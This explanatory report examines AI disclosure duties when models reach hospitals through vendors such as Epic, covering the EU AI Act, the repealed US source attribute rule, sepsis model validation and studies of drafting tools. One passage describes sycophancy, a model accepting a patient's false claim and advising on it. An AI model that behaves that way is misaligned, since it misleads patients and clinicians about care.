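# Disclosure duties when AI models reach users through other companies' platforms

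## Who stands between an AI model and the people it affects?

AI disclosure duties are legal or contractual obligations to tell someone else how an AI model behaves and where it fails. Companies that train models often do not sell them directly to the people who use them, which makes these duties more complicated. For example, a bank may buy software for screening loan applications, or a hospital may buy an electronic record system. Either product may contain a large language model (software that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text) that the buyer did not choose. The company that trained the model may have no contract with the buyer, and may not even know that the buyer uses its model.

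US and EU law have approached the problem differently. A US federal rule required vendors of health record software to give their customers a list of facts about the predictive tools supplied with it. The health department finalised the rule's repeal in October 2026. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, divides duties among the companies that train models, the companies that build products on them and the organisations that use those products. How well either approach can work depends on what each party knows, and a hospital illustrates this well.

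### One hospital, two uses of one model

Suppose a patient writes to her hospital through its online portal. Software inside the record system reads the message, looks at the relevant parts of her record and drafts a reply. WashU, a university in St. Louis, describes the tool its clinicians use in roughly this way. A clinician then edits or discards the draft and sends an answer. The US software company Epic makes the record system, and it announced the drafting feature as one of its first two generative AI products with Microsoft.

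When a hospital uses AI to draft replies to patients' messages, several companies and people stand between the model and the patient. OpenAI trains the language model, Microsoft hosts it on its cloud service, Azure, and Epic builds it into the record system it sells. The hospital switches the feature on, the clinician reads the draft, and the result affects the patient. In general terms, OpenAI is the model developer, Epic the platform vendor, the hospital the deployer and the patient the affected person. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement at a large Dutch academic hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 messages between March and June 2024.

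The same chain could supply a model that scores how urgently each patient in the emergency department needs care, instead of one that drafts replies. Hospitals already do this scoring, called triage, by hand. One common scale, the Emergency Severity Index, has five levels and is based on both how ill patients are and how many resources they will probably need. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* reports a test of several language models on the past records of 39,375 patients at one university hospital. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, drew on 228,104 children's emergency visits. They gave GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, pairs of clinical notes and asked which child was the more urgent case. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the two children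 differed more in urgency. This test also used past records, so it did not delay any child's care.

A poor triage score can leave a seriously ill child in the waiting room, whereas a poor draft mostly wastes the clinician's time, since the Dutch system did not let anyone send a draft without reviewing it first. The law may also treat the two uses differently. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues classified their drafting tool as outside the EU's medical device rules, arguing that it had no medical purpose and did not support clinical decisions. That argument would be hard to make for a triage score.

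In practice, the two are less distinct than they seem. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026), a presentation on the US health system Emory Healthcare, describes a second AI tool that works on the same patient messages as the drafting tool and marks about 3% of them as urgent.

Hospitals also get such features in bulk, and a hospital that turns on fifty tools at once relies heavily on what the vendor has told it. Epic says more than 75% of its health system customers use generative AI. Inspira Health in New Jersey started its new record system with more than 50 of Epic's AI and digital tools running from the first day (Becker's Hospital Review, *Inspira launches Epic EHR with 50 AI suite tools*). Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held back 50 Epic AI features and planned to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50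 Epic AI features*).

### What each of them can see and change

OpenAI knows the most about the model. It chose the training data and ran the training that set the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. But it does not see how the hospital uses the model. Microsoft states in its documentation that OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts (the text that goes into the model) or to the model's answers. When the Dutch team was preparing its tool, the model rendered "hearing loss" as "no ears". The team caught and corrected the mistake, but OpenAI would have learned of it only if somebody had reported it.

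Microsoft runs the model, so prompts and answers pass through its machines. Its software filters both for harmful content and checks for patterns of use that break the terms of service. Microsoft employees may read a sample of what the software flags. Customers can apply to have this human review switched off, and it was off at the Dutch hospital. These checks are meant to detect abuse, and nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that they would catch a polite, well-formed reply that gives the wrong dose.

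Epic cannot see the training data, but it decides a great deal about the finished product. It picks the models on offer and decides what software can send them from the patient's record. The Dutch hospital used four categories of message that Epic had chosen, and so did UW Health in Wisconsin, according to *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*. Each category had its own set of standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which went to the model along with the patient's message and details such as age, allergies and medication. A company can alter a model more deeply by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on the company's own examples. Microsoft offers fine-tuning to its cloud customers, and the altered model is available only to the customer that fine-tuned it.

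Hospitals differ in how much they can change. At the Dutch hospital, a team of medical and technical experts from several centres wrote the prompts, tried each version on at least 20 old messages per category, and made the wording final at launch. The clinicians who used the tool could not see the prompts, and an agreement with Epic kept the researchers from publishing them. Emory's own staff reworked the prompts. For example, they deleted a standing instruction to answer by simply asking the patient to book an appointment. Emory also chose which departments got the tool and required clinicians to pass a quiz before using it.

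Snider reports that the model behind Emory's tool kept changing, from GPT-3.5 through several versions to GPT-5.1 in April 2026. The newest drafts were long, invited patients to continue the conversation and included unrequested advice about what to do if symptoms got worse. New standing instructions stopped this, and one of them told the model to leave out precautionary emergency advice unless a prompt explicitly called for it. There may be good reasons for that instruction, since Emory's policy is to telephone patients whose symptoms need a closer look. But omitting the advice is a clinical decision, and Snider doesn't say whether Epic or Emory wrote the instruction.

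A hospital can learn a fair amount by testing a system from outside. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 selected messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two systems that the institution managed itself, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The sample is small, and the comparison did not establish that any of the systems was clinically safe. If the gap is real, the hospital can infer from a low rating that something is wrong with the drafts, but not whether the cause is the model, the prompt or the choice of patient data. Only the vendor may be able to find that out.

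The clinician sees the message, the record and the draft, and can change every word. The Dutch clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those, or about a quarter of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. So the human check on message drafting is real. It may not carry over to triage, because a clinician who sees only a score of 3 has very little to help them notice a mistake, unlike one reading a draft.

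The patient sees the least of all: a reply, or a place in the queue.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Microsoft-funded project, concludes that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture of how the system works. It gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the organisation at the end. A company may keep what it knows to itself, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination, such as a new model with an old prompt, and appear only once the hospital starts using the product. Disclosure duties directly address commercial secrecy, but they do much less about risks that nobody has noticed yet, because a company has nothing to disclose until somebody runs a test or reports a failure back up the chain.

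### "Provider" and other traps

The terms for these parties are inconsistent, and "provider" is the most confusing. In US health law and everyday hospital speech, a provider is a doctor, hospital or other caregiver, and the UW Health paper uses the word this way in its title. In the EU's AI Act, the word refers to a party near the opposite end of the chain. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes this provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Staff at an American hospital could easily think that an EU document about "provider obligations" is about hospitals. It is safest to use "provider" only in the EU sense and to call doctors and hospitals by those names.

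"Deployer" is nearly as confusing. The AI Act uses it for the organisation that uses a system in its work, here the hospital. Reed and colleagues, who find the Act's terms unhelpful, use it for the company in the middle.

| In the example | Plain term | EU AI Act | US certification rules | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | model developer | provider of a general-purpose AI model | other party | developer |
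| Epic | platform vendor | downstream provider | developer of certified health IT | deployer |
| Hospital | deployer | deployer | customer or user | user |
| Patient | affected person | affected person | patient | recipient |

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, as with most large language models. A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on a model, whether its own or someone else's. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk or in a regulated product, such as many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use, a document that tells deployers how to use the system and what its limits are.

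In the US, certified health IT is record software that has passed the federal certification programme run by ONC, the health department's technology office. In its guide to the rule, ONC (2024) defined a predictive decision support intervention as software that learned from data and produces an output meant to support a decision. Source attributes were the fields of information about such a tool that certified software had to make available to its users.

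These names describe roles, and one company can fill several. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. A hospital that rewrites its vendor's prompts also takes on some of the vendor's work.

### Who has to be told

Disclosures can be grouped by who receives them. Some information goes to companies that build on a model, as when OpenAI documents a model for Epic. Some goes to deployers, as when Epic explains a feature's limits to a hospital. People affected by the model may receive a notice that AI helped write a message, or an explanation of a decision. Regulators and the public may receive reports and published summaries.

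*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces disclosure duties under the AI Act for software that screens job applicants. The model's developer publishes a summary and gives more specific information to the company building the software. That company supplies the personnel department with the software and instructions for using it. The department tells applicants what part the system played in the decision and must explain the decision to any applicant who asks. Each step depends on the one before it, so the department would struggle to explain a decision if the software company had not explained the system to it.

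A duty to disclose information at one step does not bring it to everyone further along. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers sign voluntarily, a signatory must give its model documentation to downstream providers within 14 days of a request, and to the EU's AI Office when the office asks for it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the developer must also publish a separate summary of the training content, but that the public may get only part of the model documentation, a summary of it or none of it. So Epic could hold a full set of documents on a model while its hospital customers hold none. Whether the hospitals get anything depends on a different duty, which falls on Epic. A notice telling patients that AI drafted their message gives the hospital no information about how often the drafts are wrong. *Transparency as Answerability*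 (2026) argues more generally that when the law divides obligations between organisations, it also divides the questions people can ask and the information available to answer them.

Nearly every discussion of these duties mentions the model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to state a model's intended uses and to publish test results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups. The idea spread well beyond Google. ONC, for example, hoped that its source attributes would give health care a common baseline for building its own model cards.

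A model card describes the model, though, rather than the product the hospital uses. Even a fully honest card for GPT-4 would contain nothing about Epic's four message categories or the prompts that the Dutch clinicians couldn't see.

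## What does a deployer need to know about a model inside someone else's product?

The information a hospital needs about a built-in model depends on the decisions it has to make. It must decide whether to switch the tool on, and for which patients. If the tool produces a score, someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. The hospital should test the tool on its own patients before relying on it, and staff need to know how closely to check the output. The hospital also needs a way to tell when to switch the tool off. Banks and employers face much the same decisions when they buy software that scores applicants.

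The table lists the information each decision calls for and who has it first, meaning who could supply it without running a new study.

| Decision | What the hospital needs to know | Who has it first |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to switch it on | The intended use, the test results, and what counted as a correct answer in those tests | Platform vendor; model developer for tests of the model alone |
| For which patients | Whose records went into training and testing, results by ward and patient group, and when the output is unreliable | Platform vendor; model developer for a language model's training data |
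| At what threshold | Missed cases and false alerts at each possible score | Platform vendor |
| At what threshold | How common the condition is locally, and how many alerts staff can handle | Hospital |
| How to test it locally | The model version, the prompt, and which parts of the record the software sends to the model | Platform vendor |
| How to supervise staff | Which mistakes recur, and which ones are hard to spot | Platform vendor, if its customers report back; otherwise the hospital |
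| When to stop | Changes to the model or the prompt | Model developer and platform vendor |
| When to stop | Alert volumes, complaints and missed cases | Hospital |

The US rule on source attributes covered part of the information on this list that a vendor can supply. But some of the information exists only inside the hospital, so hospitals would have to gather it themselves even if the vendor disclosed everything. The best-documented example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

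### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a fairly simple statistical formula that uses data from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates about every 15 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert at a score between five and eight. A committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose six.

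Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked how well the model had worked there. They compared its scores with what had happened to each patient in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

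At the alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but caught only 33% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709. Many of the detections were of little use because clinicians had already started treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

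An AUROC is easy to misread as the share of cases a model catches. In *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) described the model as 63% effective at detecting sepsis early. A hospital committee that took this literally would expect the model to catch nearly twice as many cases as it did.

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that its figure was much higher because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. This definition is imprecise because hospitals bill inconsistently and clinicians miss cases.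 The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by picking up signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to act, it fell to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Some decline is to be expected, because early scores rest on fewer test results. But 0.47 is the most relevant figure for a hospital, which buys a warning system to learn things its clinicians don't already know.

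Epic had therefore given its customers an accuracy figure that was defensible under Epic's own definitions. To use the figure, a hospital also had to know which patients Epic had counted as having sepsis and at what point Epic had stopped counting scores. A disclosure rule that required only "accuracy" would not have prevented the problem.

However, MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whose clinicians could see Epic's sepsis alert got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. Pharmacists there also received the alerts. MetroHealth was reporting on its own study, but the result is plausible because a mediocre alert may still help if somebody is ready to act on it. Each hospital has to find out for itself whether the alert helps, since the vendor does not control who responds.

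### Why a vendor's figures do not transfer

Another hospital that relied on Michigan's figures instead of Epic's would still misjudge its own alerts.

At Michigan the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, which is its sensitivity. It raised no alert for 83% of the patients without sepsis, which is its specificity. A nurse who receives an alert needs a different number: the chance that this patient has sepsis. Statisticians call it the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common sepsis is in the hospital:

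positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

Among 10,000 patients at a hospital with Michigan's 7% sepsis rate, 700 would have sepsis, and the model would flag 231 of them. It would also flag 17% of the other 9,300, producing 1,581 false alerts. About one in eight alerts (231 of 1,812) would therefore be correct. The proportion in the study's raw counts is nearly the same, at 843 of 6,971.

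At a second hospital, 2% of patients have sepsis. Among 10,000 patients there, the same model flags 66 of the 200 with sepsis and raises 1,666 false alerts among the rest, so only 66 of 1,732 alerts are right, or about one in 26. Staff respond to almost as many alerts as staff at the first hospital but find less than a third as many patients with sepsis.

Sensitivity and specificity vary between hospitals, although the calculation assumes they stay the same. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. At a hospital with little sepsis, the model might therefore distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it better than it did at Michigan, while a smaller share of its alerts is correct. The hospital cannot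 work out the net effect from the vendor's figures, even if they are accurate.

How people use the alerts matters too. At Michigan, a clinician who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that the number rose to 109 for a clinician who responded to every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

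### The second version

Epic had started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). For the new version, which reached customers in 2022, Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, switched to a more flexible model built from many small decision trees, and let each hospital train the model on data from its own past patients.

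These changes helped. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had trained it on local data. It beat the old version at every site and on every measure. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and the independent results were close to that or better. The sites still differed a good deal:

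| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began in the first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, yet a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The difference in alert thresholds is more worrying. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, with no explanation on the screen.

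The last row reflects a limit that Epic found in its own tests. In the first hour of a patient's stay, the model's scores are unreliable until the result of a routine blood test arrives. Following Epic's advice, the researchers discarded these scores and the patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. At Michigan, those patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases. Epic could describe this limit in a sentence and save hospitals a lot of work discovering it themselves.

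The evidence is weaker because the researchers collected their data after the alerts had gone live. An alert may prompt a clinician to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The sepsis rate at each site did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

A hospital can avoid the problem by testing the tool silently before anyone uses it. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, did this with the new version in 2024. The software scored every adult patient every 15 minutes and stored the results where clinicians could not see them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores with outcomes in 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions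 of sepsis.

About two-thirds of the encounters behind the 0.89 were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and a model can easily give them lower scores than the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants to use the tool on its wards should ask for the figure for admitted patients.

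A deployer also has to ask which version of the model it has. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organisations using the new version for live predictions and more than 100 still on the old one.

### Language models have no single score

Researchers can check a sepsis prediction against whether the patient develops sepsis. A summary of a patient's record is harder to check because it can leave out something important even if every sentence in it is true.

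*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool in Epic's record system that summarises a patient's earlier notes. Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried it on recent records in 2024 and wrote comments on 147 summaries. They praised the content 71 times. They complained of missing information 46 times and confusing information 20 times, but reported invented or wrong statements only five times. One summary left out a kidney transplant work-up that was in one of the notes it summarised. Another described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had written "severe".

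These are counts of comments, so they don't give an error rate. They probably also understate omissions, because a missing fact leaves no suspicious sentence for a physician to check against the record.

Error rates also depend heavily on what researchers count. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found invented content in 42% of 100 GPT-4 summaries and omissions in 47%, though most of the errors had little potential for harm. A study by Asgari and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. The first study checked whole summaries, while the second checked 12,999 individual sentences. Kahl and colleagues put the number of notes in Asgari's study at 450, or about 29 sentences per note. If the inventions fell at random, roughly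 35% of the notes would contain at least one, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either that figure or 1.47%.

Performance also varies with the task, even within the care of one disease. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which Emory's drafting tool has used, scored 94.7 out of 100 for its decisions about diagnosis and 94.3 for treatment, but only 54.2 for staging, which means working out how far the cancer has spread. An average of these scores would be a poor guide for a hospital that wanted help with staging.

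A language model may also go along with a mistake in the text it receives, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a patient writes that her surgeon told her to stop taking her blood thinner, but the surgeon said no such thing. A draft reply might accept the claim and offer advice about the next few days. Tests that use only accurate questions will not reveal this weakness. A hospital can put deliberate mistakes into its own test messages, or ask whether the vendor has done so in its tests.

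### Tests of the model and tests of the product

The summary tool in San Diego also shows how far a product can fall short of the model behind it. In the late summer of 2024 it still ran the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Epic had capped the notes and the summary together at 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and one physician complained that this left room for only two notes. GPT-5.1 can take in 400,000 tokens. Every clinic also got the same fixed prompt, although an emergency physician and a family doctor look for different things in a record. Kahl and colleagues think this probably caused some of the omissions, and they expect similar results at other hospitals because Epic supplied the prompt to all of them. A hospital could not have learned any of this from OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4, and only Epic had the cap, the prompt and the model version in one place.

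The wording of a prompt can have large effects on a model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their focused questions with broad, open-ended ones, all 30 models made worse decisions. Detailed, checklist-like questions led to better decisions, but the answers were less faithful to the patient's record and broke more safety requirements. In a product like Epic's, the standing prompt supplies most of the question, so a hospital that knows only the model's test scores doesn't know much of what shapes the answers its staff will get.

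Some prompts affect safety directly. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes research in which radiation oncologists judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's replies to patients would be risky to send unedited and that 0.6% carried a risk of death. The usual reason was that the reply conveyed too little urgency. GPT-4 is old, and newer models may do better. But the instruction in Emory's tool to leave out precautionary emergency advice bears on this same failure, and testing the model alone would not reveal that instruction.

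A deployer also needs to know which data the software retrieves from the record and passes to the model. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* examined 201 drafted replies in primary care. The model received information such as the patient's medications but not the notes from clinic visits. Of the 139 replies to general messages, 52 fell short in gathering information, for example by failing to ask suitable follow-up questions. Clinicians who know that the model never received the notes can check them before sending a draft.

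Platform vendors may fine-tune a model too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that this can remove a model's safety training even when the new examples contain nothing harmful, and that most well-meaning developers probably don't realise it. Retesting is necessary but may be inconclusive, because Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety can change with the choice of test. So a vendor that reports a safety result for a fine-tuned model should also name the test it used.

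The finished products can still work well. At a Dutch academic hospital, reviewers compared 292 discharge summaries from a tool in the record system with summaries that physicians had written for the same patients. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports no significant difference in correctness. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the tool's version in 85.3%. The hospital tested the whole product before putting it into routine use. Deployers need this kind of evidence, and a model developer cannot produce it alone.

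### Whether staff catch the mistakes

The best evidence on whether clinicians catch errors in drafts is discouraging, even though they edit most of what they send. Vendors and hospitals usually answer worries about errors by pointing out that a clinician reviews every draft, but a clinician can edit a draft without finding what is wrong with it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors. One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one got a medicine's name wrong, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician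 caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The study was small, and the patients were fictitious. Physicians who knew the patient and had the full record might do better. But more than a fifth of these drafts contained a serious error, and the proportion may well be lower in practice. The researchers argue that people pay less attention when a tool is usually right, so physicians could then miss a larger share of the errors. If so, a hospital cannot assume that its clinicians will catch errors as reliably when the model improves.

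Careful review also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, which found that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health care staff at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had many drafts to look at for no benefit. Changing the prompt raised use from 12% to 20%.

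Telling staff to "check the output" is therefore weak guidance. It would be more useful to tell them that the tool tends to leave things out, or that it plays down urgent symptoms. The vendor is best placed to know about these tendencies, if its customers report the errors they find.

### When to stop

The people who use a tool may be the first to notice that it should be switched off. The Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). That was more than a year before the hospital's researchers published their evaluation of the model. The nurses could tell there were too many alerts without knowing how the model worked.

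A failing language model gives no such obvious signal, because the number of drafts or summaries stays the same when their quality drops. The hospital has to collect reports of errors, and ratings alone can miss faults. In San Diego, Epic required the physicians to rate each summary as positive or negative, and they rated 133 of the 208 summaries positive. The hospital also invited written comments, which Epic did not require. Some of the summaries rated positive had faults that only the comments described.

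## What did the US source attribute rule require of health record vendors?

The source attribute rule required vendors of certified health record software to describe each predictive tool they supplied, using 31 standard fields. It was part of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a larger regulation known as HTI-1. ONC published HTI-1 on 9 January 2024, and vendors had to meet its decision support requirements from January 2025.

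Those requirements end in late December 2026. The repeal takes effect on 28 December, and three of its amendments follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. At the proposal stage, ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* scheduled the decision support change for the earlier date.

### A voluntary programme with Medicare behind it

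HTI-1 and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the regulation that contains the repeal, both describe the certification programme as voluntary. But Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, gives smaller payment increases to hospitals that do not show they use certified record software. It also considers the use of certified software when setting payments for many doctors. Few hospitals can afford to lose that money, so vendors need a certificate to sell them record systems.

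To count for Medicare, the software must include the basic functions in the regulations' Base EHR (electronic health record) definition, one of which is decision support. For more than a decade, vendors had to show a few facts about rule-based reminders and alerts, such as the clinical guideline behind a reminder and who had paid for its development. ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023) explains that a new requirement, which also covered predictive tools, replaced the old one in the Base EHR definition on 1 January 2025. Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to certify their products to it, according to ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024). A vendor that missed the deadline could have left its customers with software that no longer met Medicare's terms.

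A vendor could comply with the rule without supplying any predictive tools, but it still had to build the 31 fields into its software so that hospitals could fill them in for tools from other sources.

Medicare gave ONC leverage only over companies that sell health record software. OpenAI doesn't need federal certification to sell access to a language model, so ONC had no comparable leverage over it.

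### Which tools counted as predictive

Under ONC's final definition, a predictive decision support intervention is technology that supports decision-making and relies on models or algorithms that "derive relationships from training data". Its output must also result in a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. In practice, the most important question was whether the software had learned from data or followed rules that people had written. HTI-1 gave examples of both:

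| Probably covered | Probably not covered |
|---|---|
| A sepsis model that learned from past patients' records | SOFA, an organ failure score that experts agreed on |
| Software that learned who usually answers which messages, and routes new ones accordingly | Software that routes messages by fixed rules |
| A model that learned to estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital | The formula for body mass index |
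| A language model that drafts clinical notes | Software that makes a scanned document searchable |

The definition applied regardless of how complex or risky a tool was. ONC rejected several commenters' requests to cover only high-risk tools, pointing out that even models for scheduling appointments had worked badly enough to harm patients. It also declined to exempt tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as medical devices. The FDA decides whether a device is safe and effective, whereas ONC wanted users to have information about it. The two agencies coordinated their requirements so that a manufacturer could use much of the same information for both.

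Language models were more controversial. Some commenters objected that the definition could cover general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, which work very differently from a risk score. ONC kept language models in the definition whenever they support decision-making, and rejected the idea that they are complete "black-boxes" about which a vendor can say nothing useful.

ONC's guide to the rule also gave a technical reason. It excluded unsupervised learning, in which software looks for patterns in data without correct answers to learn from, because vendors could not sensibly fill in many of the fields for it. A language model does have correct answers, because it learns to predict the next word in a text and the text shows what that word was. ONC therefore concluded that a vendor could readily assess the model's accuracy. This argument is weak, because a model can predict words very well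 and still leave a kidney transplant work-up out of a summary. ONC acknowledged that extra tests for a particular use might help, but those tests matter most to a hospital.

HTI-1's examples did not include drafting replies to patients. A drafting tool probably fits the definition, since a draft recommends what to tell the patient, but ONC left vendors to decide whether a tool met it. A US vendor might have argued, as the Dutch hospital did under EU law, that its drafting tool did not support clinical decisions. That argument would have been weaker in the US because ONC's definition also covered administrative decisions.

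### Why ONC narrowed its proposal

ONC's original proposal, from April 2023, was much broader than the final rule. It would have applied to any predictive tool that the vendor's software "enables or interfaces with". Software enabled a tool if the tool's calculations ran inside it, even if the hospital or another company had written the tool. Software interfaced with an outside tool if it launched the tool or showed users the tool's results. Each vendor would have had to declare, yes or no, whether its software did either.

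Vendors objected that they often could not know whether "yes" or "no" was correct. A vendor's "no" would become wrong if a single hospital later connected a start-up's stroke warning app to its record system. Many vendors expected to answer "yes" to be safe, which would have defeated the purpose of offering a choice. They also doubted that they could get information from companies with which they had no contract.

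Other commenters worried that a large record vendor might receive confidential details about a start-up's competing product and then misuse them or refuse to display them.

In the final version, ONC limited the duty to fill in the fields to tools "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT Module" (the certified product). A vendor supplied a tool if it had "explicitly offered or provided its customers the technical capability" to use it, no matter who had developed it. If a vendor's subsidiary had developed the tool, ONC treated the vendor as the developer.

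ONC wanted a vendor's duties to depend on the vendor's own decisions, so that a customer could not create new duties for the vendor by connecting an app. ONC also expected a vendor that built another company's tool into its product to know that tool fairly well, because the two companies would probably work closely and have a formal business relationship.

The objection about knowledge is persuasive, since a vendor cannot describe a tool it doesn't know its customer is using. But ONC's solution left nobody with a duty to describe that tool. ONC could not easily have moved the duty to the start-up, because ONC's authority under the programme covers developers of certified software.

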